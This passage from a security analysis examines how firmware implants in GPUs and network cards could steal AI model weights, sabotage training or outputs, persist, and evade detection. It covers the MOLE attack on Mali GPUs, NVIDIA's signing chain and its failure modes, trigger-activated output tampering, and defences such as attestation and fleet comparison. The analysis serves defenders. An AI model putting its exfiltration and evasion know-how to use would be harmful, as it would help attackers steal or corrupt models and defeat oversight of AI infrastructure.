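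The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) is the first controller to start. It runs permanent code inside the GPU as soon as the GPU powers on, without waiting for the host, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*. It is the GPU's internal root of trust, and no other firmware may run until it has started the chain of checks.

The GPU System Processor (GSP) initializes the GPU, manages its resources and carries out the driver's requests, including requests to copy data out of GPU memory. Gu and colleagues recorded 453 such reads and 3,941 writes into GPU memory while one virtual machine was running. Because the GSP already reads GPU memory in normal operation, hostile firmware on it could probably read the weights too.

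The GPU's Secure Processor (SEC2) performs many of the operations in confidential computing, a mode that protects a customer's data from the server's operator. In this mode, the GPU encrypts traffic between itself and the customer's virtual machine and blocks access from the rest of the host. SEC2 decrypts incoming data, wipes memory that is no longer needed and produces the attestation report, which it signs with a key derived from a secret that NVIDIA burned into the chip.

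The division of labor between the FSP and SEC2 is uncertain. NVIDIA attributed attestation to the FSP in a 2023 talk but to SEC2 in its patents. Gu and colleagues inferred from the driver's code that SEC2 can start the GSP on Blackwell GPUs, but the Linux kernel documentation describes a start-up process on Hopper and Blackwell that doesn't involve SEC2. Blackwell may support both methods.

The choice of controller would matter more to an attacker than these details. Control of the GSP would give access to data. Control of SEC2 could expose encryption keys and might allow a false attestation report. Control of the FSP could be even more useful, because the FSP accepts or rejects the firmware that starts the GSP. NVIDIA's signature checks protect all three.

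### Firmware on the card and firmware from the driver

NVIDIA's driver normally includes the GSP's main firmware as a file on the host. Each time the GPU starts, the driver supplies a small first program and the much larger firmware. The FSP checks the first program, which then checks and loads the larger firmware. The GPU keeps this firmware in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off.

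An implant in the GSP's firmware would therefore have to be stored somewhere else, most simply in the driver's files. It could return after every reboot, but reinstalling the operating system and driver from a clean source would remove it. In this respect it would be more like GrayFish, the Equation Group's disk-based spying platform, than the drive-firmware implant that could reinstall such a platform after a wipe.

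The card also has permanent storage. The Linux kernel documentation's *VBIOS* describes what one GPU from the older Ampere generation keeps there, including start-up code, security firmware and a driver that lets the host display graphics before its operating system loads. *FWSEC (Firmware Security)*, from the same documentation, explains that the security firmware checks and loads firmware for several other controllers after a reset. Only a GPU implant in this storage would be as persistent as a drive implant. It could survive a wiped disk and a new operating system, and it would stay with the card if someone moved the card to another server.

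The card's storage holds settings as well as code. On Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, these settings include whether confidential computing is on and whether the memory corrects its own errors. The GPU applies them each time it starts, so an attacker who changed one could weaken the card's protection across reboots without installing any code.

An implant could also use both kinds of firmware, much as the Cisco firewall implant RayInitiator kept a small program in the start-up code and loaded the larger spying program later. On a GPU, the small program would sit in the card's storage and alter the GSP's firmware as the driver loaded it. No one has demonstrated this on an NVIDIA GPU, and it would require defeating the signature checks at two stages.

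### What each device can see and reach

A hard drive is useful to an attacker because the host boots from it. A GPU holds more valuable data, and a network card connects to other machines.

| | Hard drive | GPU | Network card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data it handles | Stored files, encrypted if the host encrypts them | Weights in use, inputs and outputs, all unencrypted | Network traffic, encrypted if the sender encrypts it |
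| Access to host memory | Yes, unless an IOMMU limits it | Yes, unless an IOMMU limits it | Yes, unless an IOMMU limits it |
| Way to send data out | None of its own | Through a network card, directly in some servers | Yes, at least to other machines in the cluster |
| Way to start code on the host | Substitute boot record | Start-up code on the card, if the host runs it | Start-up code on the card, or an operating system loaded over the network |
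| Known implants outside a laboratory | IRATEMONK | None | The CIA's modified Apple adapter |

The devices differ in the first row because the host can encrypt data it sends to a drive or network card, but a GPU needs its data unencrypted while the model runs. Gu and colleagues point out that this is true even in confidential computing mode.

In *Understanding The Security of Discrete GPUs* (2017), Zhu, Kim and colleagues demonstrated what the second row describes on an older NVIDIA card. They altered the firmware of a small controller on the card so that it kept doing its normal job but could also read and write any part of the host's memory. To install the firmware, the attacker needed to load code into the host's kernel, but only briefly.

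Zhu and colleagues also got around the IOMMU, the hardware filter that is supposed to keep a device out of memory it has no permission to use, even in the setting that experts then considered the most secure. An IOMMU keeps a temporary copy of recent permissions, which the operating system has to clear when a permission ends. The researchers exploited this to let the GPU reach memory after its permission had ended. More recently, the GPUBreach attack, which corrupts GPU memory instead of altering firmware, got past an active IOMMU through a flaw in the GPU driver, according to University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability*.

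*Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)*, a page in the Linux kernel documentation that covers Ampere and earlier designs, shows that NVIDIA's controllers can transfer data to and from both host and GPU memory. The controllers have their own protection unit, which restricts these transfers. A hostile program in a less privileged controller might therefore reach much less than the 2017 attack did.

A GPU is less well placed than a drive to start code on the host. A server reads its operating system from the boot drive every time it starts, but it may never need the graphics driver stored on a GPU, since some data-center GPUs have no screen to drive. An administrator can also often set a server to ignore start-up code on its cards. Network cards are better placed than GPUs because some clusters load operating systems over the network, and the card then delivers the operating system much as a boot drive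 would. An implant in the card could try to substitute its own version, although the host may check the signature on what it receives.

An implant in a network card also has limited ways to send data out. The B300's cluster cards connect to GPUs in other servers, and the cluster network may have no internet connection. An implant would be better placed in one of the data processing units, which connect to the storage and management networks. There it could copy a model's weights as they load, unless the company had encrypted them.

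The network cards that connect a cluster's servers can also carry a model's weights, because some training methods divide the weights among many GPUs, which repeatedly send one another the parts they need. When a model is only answering questions, the traffic between servers usually consists of intermediate results, and a thief could not simply copy the model from those.

### Hostile firmware in a Mali GPU

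*MOLE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) is the best demonstration of what hostile GPU firmware can do. It describes an attack on Arm's Mali GPUs, which are common in phones and small computers but not used in AI clusters. The attack targeted a trusted execution environment, a protected area meant to keep data safe even from the machine's own operating system.

Several research teams had built such environments for Mali with a small layer of trusted code. The untrusted GPU driver handles only encrypted data. The trusted layer then puts the data into protected memory, decrypts it there and lets the GPU work on it. In principle, the driver never has access to unencrypted data.

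The designs did not account for the controller inside the GPU, a small processor that schedules the GPU's tasks. The driver loads the controller's firmware from the host when the GPU starts, and nothing checks a signature. An intruder who already has kernel privileges, meaning control of the core of the operating system, can therefore replace the firmware without physical access to the machine.

Lu and colleagues tested the weakness in three steps. First, they altered the firmware to write a recognizable value to ordinary memory after a reset. The value appeared, which showed that the controller had accepted unverified firmware. They then had the firmware write the same value to protected memory, and that also succeeded. Finally, they made their code run whenever the host submitted a task.

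These abilities were enough for a complete attack, in which the hostile firmware waited until the trusted layer had decrypted the data, then read it from protected memory. The controller has its own memory protection, but the operating system's kernel or the firmware can switch it off.

*FAARM* (Hasan, 2025), a later paper that proposes a defense, reports that MOLE could copy data out of protected memory at more than 40 megabytes per second. It could also change the results of AI models, for example by making an image classifier give the wrong label, while everything looked normal from outside. The attack caused negligible slowdown.

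MOLE is strong evidence that a GPU's controller can undermine protections built around the GPU. It is weaker evidence about NVIDIA's data-center GPUs, because the attack depended on the missing signature check. The hardware also differs. In *SoK*, a survey of trusted execution environments for accelerators, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) note that Arm's GPUs share the host's main memory, while NVIDIA's have separate memory. Hasan writes that the weakness also affects cloud accelerators, but the reported attack was on Mali. Lu and colleagues were more careful, noting that NVIDIA has a secure processor for verifying firmware and that AMD does not allow modified firmware on its equivalent controller.

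Hasan's defense, FAARM, adds the missing check. The manufacturer signs each firmware file, and the driver passes the file to the secure monitor, the most privileged software on an Arm chip. The monitor checks the signature and confirms that the version is newer than the last one it accepted, which stops an attacker from reinstalling an old version with known flaws. It then loads the firmware and locks the memory that holds it, so nobody can swap the code between the check and its use.

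In Hasan's tests, FAARM blocked all 50 attempts to load altered firmware and all 50 attempts to load outdated firmware. Checking the signature took 1.34 milliseconds on average, and the whole procedure took 1.56. Hasan ran the tests in a software emulation on Google Colab, a cloud programming service, without a Mali GPU. The results show that the procedure is logically sound and the cryptography is fast, but not that a real Mali chip can lock the memory as the design requires. Hasan acknowledges that FAARM still needs testing on hardware.

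A signature also shows only who issued the firmware. Lu and colleagues count about 60,000 lines of firmware-related code, compared with 5,000 for the trusted layer in one of these environments. Customers who rely on signed firmware must trust all of that code, and Arm doesn't publish the source. A flaw in genuine, signed firmware could give an attacker the same access that MOLE got by replacing the firmware.

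### Persistence

Of an attacker's possible aims, persistence has the most precedent. The NSA's drive implant, most of the ANT catalog's firmware products and the recent Cisco firewall implant all used firmware mainly to keep or restore access. An implant in the permanent storage of a GPU or network card could do the same. After the owner reinstalled the server's operating system, the implant could restore the attacker's software by writing to the host's memory or supplying start-up code.

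The risk that Zaddach and colleagues described for rented hard drives also applies to rented GPU servers, because a customer who rents a whole server may have enough control to update the firmware on its cards. Confidential computing is meant to withstand this, since its threat model includes an attacker who rewrites a card's firmware or removes a GPU and reattaches it.

There is less laboratory evidence that an implant can persist in a GPU than that it can access data. MOLE altered firmware that the driver loads at each start. In the 2017 attack, the NVIDIA driver also reloaded the controllers' firmware whenever it initialized the GPU. Neither experiment showed an implant surviving in the card's permanent storage. The prediction that one could is based on the hard-drive cases and on GPUs having rewritable firmware storage.

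An implant could also persist outside the GPU, in any component that the owner rarely replaces and that can influence the host. An AI server has many such components.

### Stealing the weights

Copying a model's weights is the goal that a GPU implant would help with most and a hard-drive implant would help with least. At MOLE's speed of 40 megabytes per second, reading a one-terabyte model (a trillion parameters at one byte each) would take about seven hours.

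In an eight-GPU server, each GPU would normally hold about an eighth of such a model, or 125 gigabytes. An implant in one GPU could read that GPU's share in 52 minutes. To get the rest, the attacker would need implants in the other seven GPUs, or one implant that could reach their memory. Because the GPUs in a cluster are usually identical, the same implant could run on all eight. The attacker would still have to work out how the company had divided the model, then reassemble it.

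The 40-megabyte figure is only illustrative, because it comes from a phone-class chip. A controller in a data-center GPU might be able to copy data much faster, especially if it could use the GPU's own copying hardware. But it might have to go slower to avoid disrupting the model's computation.

Reading the weights may not be the hard part. When confidential computing is off, an administrator on the host can read GPU memory without altering any firmware. MOLE's attacker already controlled the host's operating system, which would be enough to read the weights on an ordinary NVIDIA server. A firmware implant gives the attacker an added advantage when confidential computing blocks the host from reading GPU memory, or when the attacker has lost control of the host but the implant remains in the card.

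The data must then leave the network. Sending one terabyte over 30 days would require a steady 0.4 megabytes per second, about a hundredth of MOLE's reading speed. That might be hard to notice among a data center's other traffic, but the server must be able to reach an outside address. A GPU implant would need help from a network card or software on the host, and perhaps from another compromised machine at the edge of the cluster.

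The drive implant built by Zaddach and colleagues returned stolen data indirectly, when the attacker read comments on a web forum. An attacker could try something similar with a GPU implant that alters a model's answers to a particular user. If each answer carried five kilobytes, a 32-byte encryption key would fit in one answer, but a terabyte would take 200 million.

Small secrets are therefore a more realistic target for firmware without a good outside connection. The 2017 attack showed that GPU firmware could search the host's memory, where it might find a password or key for the storage system that holds the weights. In the earlier cases, the Equation Group's hidden storage had room for passwords and documents but not for a large model. Router and firewall implants could copy traffic as it passed, but no public case shows a firmware implant removing anything close to a terabyte.

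Router implants are a closer precedent for an implant in a network card or data processing unit. A card that handles unencrypted weights could copy them while the model loads, without searching GPU memory or working out which controller has access to what. It would still have to store a terabyte somewhere or send the data on as it arrived, which would double the traffic during loading and might attract attention.

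### Sabotage

Sabotage is easier than theft in that nothing has to leave the cluster. The simplest form is to disable the hardware. The attackers behind iLOBleed used an implant in HP's server management controllers to wipe servers, and the NSA's intern page proposed a tool for permanently disabling network cards. An attacker who could write bad firmware to thousands of identical GPUs might stop a training run until they were repaired or replaced. The owner would notice immediately, so the attacker could probably do this only once.

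Subtly changing a model's results would be harder to notice and harder to do. MOLE showed that hostile firmware could make a small model give wrong answers on a Mali GPU. Changing a few numbers can be enough to alter a classifier's output, because it produces one label at a time. A large language model produces text piece by piece, and its calculations may be spread over many GPUs. An implant would have to find the right numbers in memory and change them consistently to alter the model's output on a particular subject. Software updates could move those numbers and break the implant.

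An attacker could activate such an implant without a separate network connection. Jeroen Domburg's modified hard drive responded to a piece of text that arrived in an ordinary web request. A user's question also reaches the GPU, as numbers instead of text, so a chosen sequence of numbers could act as the trigger. Until that sequence arrived, the model would behave normally and pass its usual tests.

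Crude interference with training would require less knowledge. Occasional arithmetic errors could waste computing time or make a model slightly worse, and engineers might blame faulty hardware. Planting a specific hidden behavior in the finished model would be much harder, because the implant would have to influence training predictably across many steps and GPUs.

Real attacks are a stronger precedent for destruction than for quiet changes to data. Researchers created the drive and Mali GPU firmware that altered data without the owner's knowledge. Analysts found no sign that the Equation Group's drive implant altered data this way, despite the group's links to the sabotage program Stuxnet.

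## What firmware signing changes

The Equation Group could rewrite a hard drive's firmware because the drive accepted whatever firmware the host sent it, whereas NVIDIA's current data-center GPUs run only firmware signed by NVIDIA. This difference is the strongest objection to treating the drive implants as a precedent. An attacker could spend ten person-months learning how a GPU's firmware works, as Zaddach and colleagues did with a drive, and still have no way to install an altered copy.

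The objection has some historical support. In 2014 NVIDIA began to require signatures on part of the firmware in its GeForce graphics cards. The volunteers behind Nouveau, an open-source driver, knew the hardware well but could not run their own code on the controller that sets the cards' running speed, so many cards stayed slow under Nouveau for years. A 2023 fix for newer cards worked by loading the GSP firmware that NVIDIA signs and distributes. This is good evidence that signing can stop skilled outsiders, but weak evidence that it would stop an intelligence agency, which has far more money and may be willing to steal keys.

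### How drive makers responded

A device can check a firmware signature before it stores an update, which is called signed updates, and every time it starts, which is called secure boot. The startup check matters because an attacker may find a way to write to the storage without using the update process, for example by opening the device. A drive that checks only updates would then run the attacker's firmware.

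Some drives already had signed updates when Kaspersky published its findings in 2015. Seagate told Reuters that it had "secure measures to prevent tampering or reverse engineering of its firmware", and manuals for its self-encrypting drives describe drives that accept only updates signed by Seagate. By about 2012, drives of this kind had often thwarted the NSA's developers.

Large buyers have since asked for both checks. The Open Compute Project, an industry group, publishes a specification for data-center solid-state drives that Microsoft and Facebook wrote in 2020. It requires a drive to verify its firmware at every update and every start, and to reject older versions with known flaws. The Equation Group's method, which relied on the drive's own update function, would fail on a drive that met this specification.

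But products can fall short of their designs. In 2018 Carlo Meijer and Bernard van Gastel of Radboud University got their own code running on several popular self-encrypting drives, in some cases through a debugging port the maker had left enabled. The drives were consumer models that predated the specification, but the result is still a reason for buyers to test a data sheet's claim of "signed firmware".

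### NVIDIA's chain of checks

On an H100, a component that started earlier must check each piece of firmware. An NVIDIA engineer described the startup order on the company's developer forum, and Gu and colleagues reconstructed the details.

On some boards, the first link is an external root of trust, a separate controller made by Microchip. It checks the firmware of the FSP, the first of the GPU's internal processors to start. Permanent code inside the FSP then checks the same firmware again, so an attacker would have to defeat checks in two chips. Boards without the external controller have only the FSP's check.

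The host's driver sends the FSP hashes, public keys and signatures along with the first program for the GSP, the processor that manages the GPU. Since the keys come from the host, the FSP must have some way to check them, presumably against a reference value fixed in the hardware. Otherwise an attacker could sign a forged program and send the matching public key with it.

The FSP copies the program before verifying it, and the program does the same with the GSP's main firmware. This order should prevent a hostile host from swapping the file between the check and its use.

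The last link is SEC2, the processor that handles much of confidential computing. According to the forum post, the GSP starts SEC2, but the handover happens inside the chip, where Gu and colleagues could not observe it. On Blackwell, SEC2 may start the GSP instead. The evidence about the GPU's identity is also mixed. NVIDIA's patents reserve the secret burned into the chip for SEC2, while the certificate that identifies the GPU corresponds to the GSP's permanent code.

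From the host, the researchers tried to read about 4.2 million positions in the GPU's control registers, the small internal stores that hold its settings. With confidential computing on, nearly all returned zero, but 1,042 still returned other values. NVIDIA has not published what most of its registers do, so outsiders cannot judge whether the exposed ones are harmless.

A more basic limit is that the firmware is closed-source. Gu and colleagues could reconstruct the order of the checks from outside, but they could not assess how well NVIDIA wrote the code that performs them.

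### Network cards

Network card makers adopted signing unevenly. In 2010 Loïc Duflot and colleagues at France's cybersecurity agency took over a Broadcom card by sending it packets that exploited a flaw in its remote-management firmware. Unlike the Equation Group with drives, they did not need to control the computer first. Ten years later, the security company Eclypsium replaced the unsigned firmware on another Broadcom card, a type common in servers, and showed that it could intercept the server's BMC traffic.

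The B300 uses NVIDIA's ConnectX-8 cluster network cards and BlueField-3 data processing units. NVIDIA's data sheets for both list secure boot with a hardware root of trust, secure firmware updates, encrypted firmware storage and attestation. They don't explain how the checks work, and outside researchers have written much less about these cards than about NVIDIA's GPUs.

Firmware signing also cannot protect all of BlueField, which is a complete computer running a Linux system that the owner chooses and maintains. NVIDIA's signature covers the layers beneath Linux. An attacker who broke into the Linux system could reach the storage traffic, including any unencrypted weights, without modifying signed firmware.

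| Device | Checks updates | Checks at every start | Basis for this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive that Zaddach and colleagues modified in 2013 | No | No | Researchers installed altered firmware |
| Solid-state drive that meets the Open Compute specification | Yes | Yes | Buyers' requirement |
| NVIDIA H100 GPU | Yes | Yes | NVIDIA's statements, partly reconstructed by Gu and colleagues |
| ConnectX-8 and BlueField-3 | Yes | Yes | NVIDIA's data sheets |

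### How signing has failed

Some signature checks have flaws. In August 2023 two enthusiasts released separate tools for installing unauthorized BIOS files on GeForce cards. The tools defeated the signature check only on cards up to the RTX 20 series, from 2018. On later cards they could install genuine firmware meant for a different model, but not altered firmware. A more serious failure affected the BMCs in servers from Supermicro, a large maker of GPU servers. NVIDIA's security team found a way to get altered firmware past the check, and Supermicro released a fix in January 2025. That September the security company Binarly reported that the fix was incomplete, and that a second flaw could also defeat the hardware root of trust on some boards. An attacker needed administrator access to the BMC first, but firmware installed this way would then have passed as genuine at every start. Supermicro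 said it knew of no attacks.

In a physical fault attack, the attacker disturbs the chip during the signature check, for instance by briefly changing its voltage, so that it makes an error. In 2021 Robert Buhren and colleagues in Berlin used this approach to run their own code on the security processor inside three generations of AMD's server chips. The same year, NVIDIA's researchers presented a fault attack on RISC-V processors, which include the FSP, GSP and SEC2, and a design change that would resist it. These attacks need laboratory skill and access to the machine. Because secure boot repeats the check at every start, the attacker would also have to repeat the disturbance, or leave hardware in the server as the NSA did with IRONCHEF. Opening a modern GPU's package to probe the chip directly would probably destroy it, according to Gu and colleagues.

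An attacker with a stolen signing key doesn't need to find a flaw. In February 2022 the group Lapsus$ broke into NVIDIA and took, by its own account, about a terabyte of data. It published the keys to two expired certificates for signing Windows software, which other criminals soon used to disguise malware as NVIDIA's. Those keys could not sign GPU firmware, and there is no public evidence that Lapsus$ got the ones that can. The group also claimed to have internal material on NVIDIA's Falcon controllers, which would make reverse engineering easier even without a key. The computer maker MSI lost more sensitive keys in 2023. Binarly found that the stolen files included firmware-signing keys for 57 products and keys for Intel's hardware-based start-up check used on 116. A manufacturer cannot easily replace the Intel keys, because the processor checks them against a value fixed in hardware.

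Correctly signed code can also contain bugs. In 2018 Kate Temkin disclosed one in the permanent start-up code of the NVIDIA chip in the Nintendo Switch console. Anyone holding the console could use it to run unsigned software, and NVIDIA could not repair the chips already sold, because the faulty code was the root of trust. That year NVIDIA began testing SPARK, a programming language that lets developers prove mathematically that certain errors are absent, and later used it for some of its most sensitive firmware. Even without a bug that runs an attacker's code, signed firmware may protect less than users assume. Gu and colleagues found that the GSP's commands are encrypted but much of the information around them is not. A hostile host could follow this traffic and might be able to repeat, drop or reorder commands.

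MOLE, the attack on Mali GPUs, needed none of these methods, because nothing checked that firmware's signature.

### The manufacturer as a route

A device can check that a signature is valid, but it cannot detect whether a hacker had access to the manufacturer's systems when the firmware was signed, or whether a court had ordered the company to sign it.

In 2019 Kaspersky reported that hackers had broken into the update system of the computer maker ASUS and distributed a malicious version of the program that installs its driver and BIOS updates. It came from the company's own servers with a genuine ASUS signature. More than 57,000 users of Kaspersky's products installed it, but the attackers were targeting only about 600 machines, which the program identified by their network card addresses. This was ordinary malware, not a firmware implant, but it combined the reach of an official update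 with the kind of careful selection that the Equation Group had used.

A government can also try to compel the manufacturer to sign code. In 2016, a US court ordered Apple to help the FBI get into a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple would have had to write a weakened version of the phone's operating system and sign it, because the phone would not run it unsigned. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case the following month after paying an outside party for a way in that did not depend on Apple's consent.

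An intelligence agency would presumably make such a request in secret. Nothing public shows that any government has asked NVIDIA to sign hostile firmware.

### China's questions about the H20

China's government has accused NVIDIA of something similar. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a GPU that NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market under US export limits. The regulator pointed to calls in the US Congress for tracking functions in exported chips. It also said that American AI experts, whom it did not name, considered NVIDIA's tracking and remote-shutdown technology mature. It published no code or test results with the accusation.

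NVIDIA replied that its chips had no backdoors that would give anyone remote access or control. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" and that such features would be a gift to hackers.

Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since China was promoting its own chips and NVIDIA wanted to keep selling there. Members of Congress were calling for a future requirement, which was not evidence about chips already on sale. But Chinese customers could not confirm NVIDIA's denial by reading the firmware, because it is closed.

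Even if NVIDIA's denial is entirely true, its accelerators could be compromised later through a firmware update. The company can sign new firmware at any time, and its customers routinely install updates. A government that secured NVIDIA's cooperation could wait until it had a target and then ask for a malicious update. A customer who refused all updates would avoid this risk but leave known flaws unpatched. The same risk applies to accelerators from Chinese manufacturers, since Chinese law requires organizations to support the state's intelligence work.

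In August 2025 Reuters reported that US officials had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of AI chips, in at least one case inside the servers themselves, to catch diversions to China. This resembles the NSA's interdiction of network equipment. The officials could locate a server without changing its GPUs' firmware.

*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December 2026 NVIDIA had stopped selling China the H200, a more powerful GPU that US rules still allowed case by case. NVIDIA had told investors to expect no revenue from China, although sales of less advanced chips there had brought in $2.4 billion in the latest quarter.

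### Location checks on exported chips

The tracking functions that worried the Chinese regulator are a response to smuggling. On 3 December 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that he believed smugglers were getting computers with the company's chips into China (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes location verification in *Tracking AI Chips* as a key proposal for enforcing US export controls.

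The main bill is the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in 2025. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic audits of the buyer's site, so the bill would not necessarily change a GPU's firmware. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that a company could hide evidence before a periodic inspection and that a year is too long.

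The bill's toughest option would require a GPU to signal its location when it comes online. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which NVIDIA is a member, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Bill Foster, a congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had privately said the company could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) adds that Foster had nothing in writing from them and that NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine.

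NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence tool already lets customers prove the identity and location of their GPUs. When Reuters described the technology in December 2025, it was optional software that used the GPU's confidential-computing features and estimated location from the delay in reaching NVIDIA's servers. On 30 November 2026, the company said it would make the tool mandatory for cloud companies outside the US that rent out its GPUs. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tool covered more than 100,000 GPUs by then and that its records feed Commerce Department audits.

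The Chip Security Act was close to becoming law in early December. Faisal reported that on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to add it to the annual defense bill. By 9 December it was in the House's final version of that bill. Congress was expected to pass the package within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

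Unlike a firmware implant, a location check is known to the chip's owner and need only report where the chip is, but it could still affect firmware security. If NVIDIA put the check in signed firmware, every exported GPU would have an extra function that communicates with the outside, and a bug in it could expose all of them. The check would also give smugglers a reason to attack the signing. A government might still insist on a firmware check, because smugglers control the host and can tamper relatively easily with a check that runs there.

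NVIDIA has already faced this problem with cryptocurrency miners. In 2021 the company limited the mining speed of some GeForce cards and said that a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the BIOS protected the limit. Within weeks NVIDIA accidentally released a test driver that removed the limit on one model. In May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed on most of the limited cards. Like chip smugglers, the miners had physical access to the cards and stood to make money from them.

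### Where the attacker's cost moves

For hard drives, the attacker's main effort was working out how each drive family's firmware operated. Signing doesn't remove that work, because an implant still has to fit the surrounding firmware, and closed or encrypted firmware makes the work slower. With signing, the attacker also needs a flaw that bypasses the signature check, a signing key, or a way to act through the manufacturer.

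The iPhone case gives a rough idea of what a flaw can cost. Senator Dianne Feinstein said in 2017 that the FBI had paid $900,000 to get into the phone. A method for a data-center GPU might cost several times more, because fewer people study those chips and they are expensive to experiment on. Even $10 million would be under 2 percent of the $652 million that the NSA requested for its GENIE hacking program in 2013. So signing probably rules out a lone researcher with a week or a few months to spare, and the laboratory projects on drives are no longer a guide to the cost of an attack. A large intelligence agency could still afford an attack.

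The spending would also be riskier. Knowledge of a drive family stayed useful for years, but a manufacturer can close a flaw with one update, after which the implant no longer installs. However, some flaws could be worth more than an implant adapted to any single drive family. GPUs of one generation share the same chain of checks, so a flaw in the FSP's permanent code might expose all of them for as long as they remained in use.

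Attackers can also avoid the signed part. The group behind RayInitiator may have done this when it moved to the operating system on Cisco's newer firewalls. An attacker facing a well-protected GPU could similarly settle for the BMC or the Linux system on a data processing unit.

Finding flaws may also be getting easier. In 2026, Google's and Anthropic's models found a UEFI flaw that people had overlooked for 18 years. Defenders can run the same models on their own code. NVIDIA has an advantage because it already has the source code, while an attacker would first have to steal or extract the firmware.

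The manufacturer's cooperation is the only item on the list that an attacker may be unable to buy. The US government can put legal pressure on NVIDIA, and the Chinese government can do the same to Chinese manufacturers. Any state other than the US that wanted altered firmware on an NVIDIA GPU would have to break into the company, recruit someone inside it or find an exploitable flaw itself.

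## Detecting and removing a firmware implant

Signature checks can fail, so owners also need ways to find and remove altered firmware. With hard drives, it took years even to learn that there was something to look for. The older of the two installers that Kaspersky recovered is time-stamped 15 June 2010. If the stamp is genuine, the tool existed for four years and eight months before Kaspersky first reported it publicly on 16 February 2015. The technique is older, since the NSA's catalog described IRATEMONK in 2008.

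### Why the drive implant went unseen

In a company statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2015), Kaspersky's Costin Raiu said that most drives had functions for writing to the firmware area but none for reading it back, which left defenders "practically blind". This was the main technical obstacle to detecting a firmware implant.

That claim was slightly too strong, because the Equation Group's own installer could copy firmware out of some Western Digital drives, using commands the manufacturer had not published. But even a defender who knew the commands would have had to rely on the drive's firmware to answer them, and altered firmware could return a clean copy. Nobody knows whether the implant did this.

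Kaspersky found the installer on Windows computers but did not find the implant in drives. It started from one unfamiliar file and found related malware by comparing files statistically and tracing the servers the malware contacted. These methods depend on files that antivirus software can collect, and it cannot collect a drive's firmware.

The evidence on the host could also disappear. Kaspersky found a timer in EquationDrug that was presumably meant to delete the program after several months without commands. GrayFish deleted itself if any stage of its launch failed. After either deletion, an implant could have stayed in the drive unnoticed.

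Few organizations were looking for firmware implants. The security company Thinkst wrote *If the NSA has been hacking everything, how has nobody seen them* after the NSA's intern page became public in 2015. Thinkst knew some companies that would quickly notice altered system files and fewer that examined their computers offline, but it described organizations able to deal with implanted firmware as "few and far between". This is one company's experience with its clients rather than a survey, but it is consistent with the lack of publicly reported implants in peripherals.

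### Inspecting firmware

The simplest check is to request a version number or a copy of the firmware from each device, but an implant that controls the firmware can falsify both. According to Amnpardaz, iLOBleed falsified version numbers in real attacks, blocking upgrades to HP's management controllers while displaying the new version number. Version numbers help an owner find outdated devices, but they are poor evidence that a device is clean. A full copy is somewhat better evidence, because the implant needs a clean version to return and its developers may make mistakes.

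An investigator can also switch the device off, so that the implant isn't running and cannot alter the result, and read its memory chip with separate equipment. However, the chip may not contain the implant. On the Western Digital drives that *Drive Firmware Security* studied, the altered code was most likely in the reserved area of the disk, and the flash chip would have looked normal. To read the reserved area reliably, the investigator would have to make the drive run trustworthy code, perhaps through a debugging connection like the one Jeroen Domburg used.

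Reading the storage on an NVIDIA GPU card could reveal altered start-up code, but not a hostile version of the GSP's main firmware, because the driver supplies that firmware at each start. The investigator would also need to check the driver's files on the host. NVIDIA's newer network cards encrypt their stored firmware, which protects it from theft but makes it harder for an owner to inspect.

Reading chips takes servers out of service, so a large company could probably check only a sample. If an attacker had infected 1 percent of the GPUs in a cluster of 9,216, a random sample of 100 would include at least one infected GPU about 63 percent of the time. If only the eight GPUs in one server were infected, the chance would fall to about 8 percent. Eight could be enough to steal a trillion-parameter model, and the Equation Group seems to have used its drive implant just as sparingly.

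Comparing the GPUs in a cluster with each other is more promising, because cards of the same model and firmware version should contain the same code. A card that differs stands out even if nobody knows what the hostile code looks like. The comparison fails if the implant supplies the data being compared. It also fails if the attacker infected every card before delivery, though comparing the cards with the manufacturer's reference values solves that problem unless the manufacturer's own release is hostile. Some differences are normal because each card stores its own settings and logs, and an implant could keep data there.

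Network monitoring can expose an implant that communicates, as it did with the FIRESTARTER firewall backdoor. An implant in a network card could hide traffic from its host but could not alter what a separate, uncompromised switch recorded. The implant could still disguise what the traffic was and where it was going.

Thinkst describes an NSA protocol in the leaked documents, FASHIONCLEFT, that hid stolen data inside packets the target's network already allowed out. The NSA then copied the data at a monitoring point along the route. The packets' destination didn't have to belong to the agency, so an investigator would have learned little by checking it.

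Large data transfers are harder to disguise than small ones, so monitoring is a better defense against the theft of a whole model than against the theft of a password. It would not detect an implant that only reinstalled software on the host, though it might detect that software.

A newer proposal, *Firmware-Based Monitoring for Bus-Based Computer Systems* by Venkataramani and Rekhi, would reconfigure components' firmware so that the components observe traffic on their shared connection, exchange their records and agree on which one an attacker has compromised. NIST, which published the paper in April 2026, calls the approach low-cost. An infected component could supply false observations, and the consensus is reliable only if most components report accurately. That could be a problem in a server with eight identical GPUs, because one implant might work on all of them.

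### What GPU attestation proves

Attestation is stronger than querying the device because the GPU signs its report with a key derived from a secret in the hardware. Gu and colleagues traced the procedure on an H100. A program called the verifier checks the report from inside the customer's protected virtual machine.

| Step | What happens | What success establishes |
|---|---|---|
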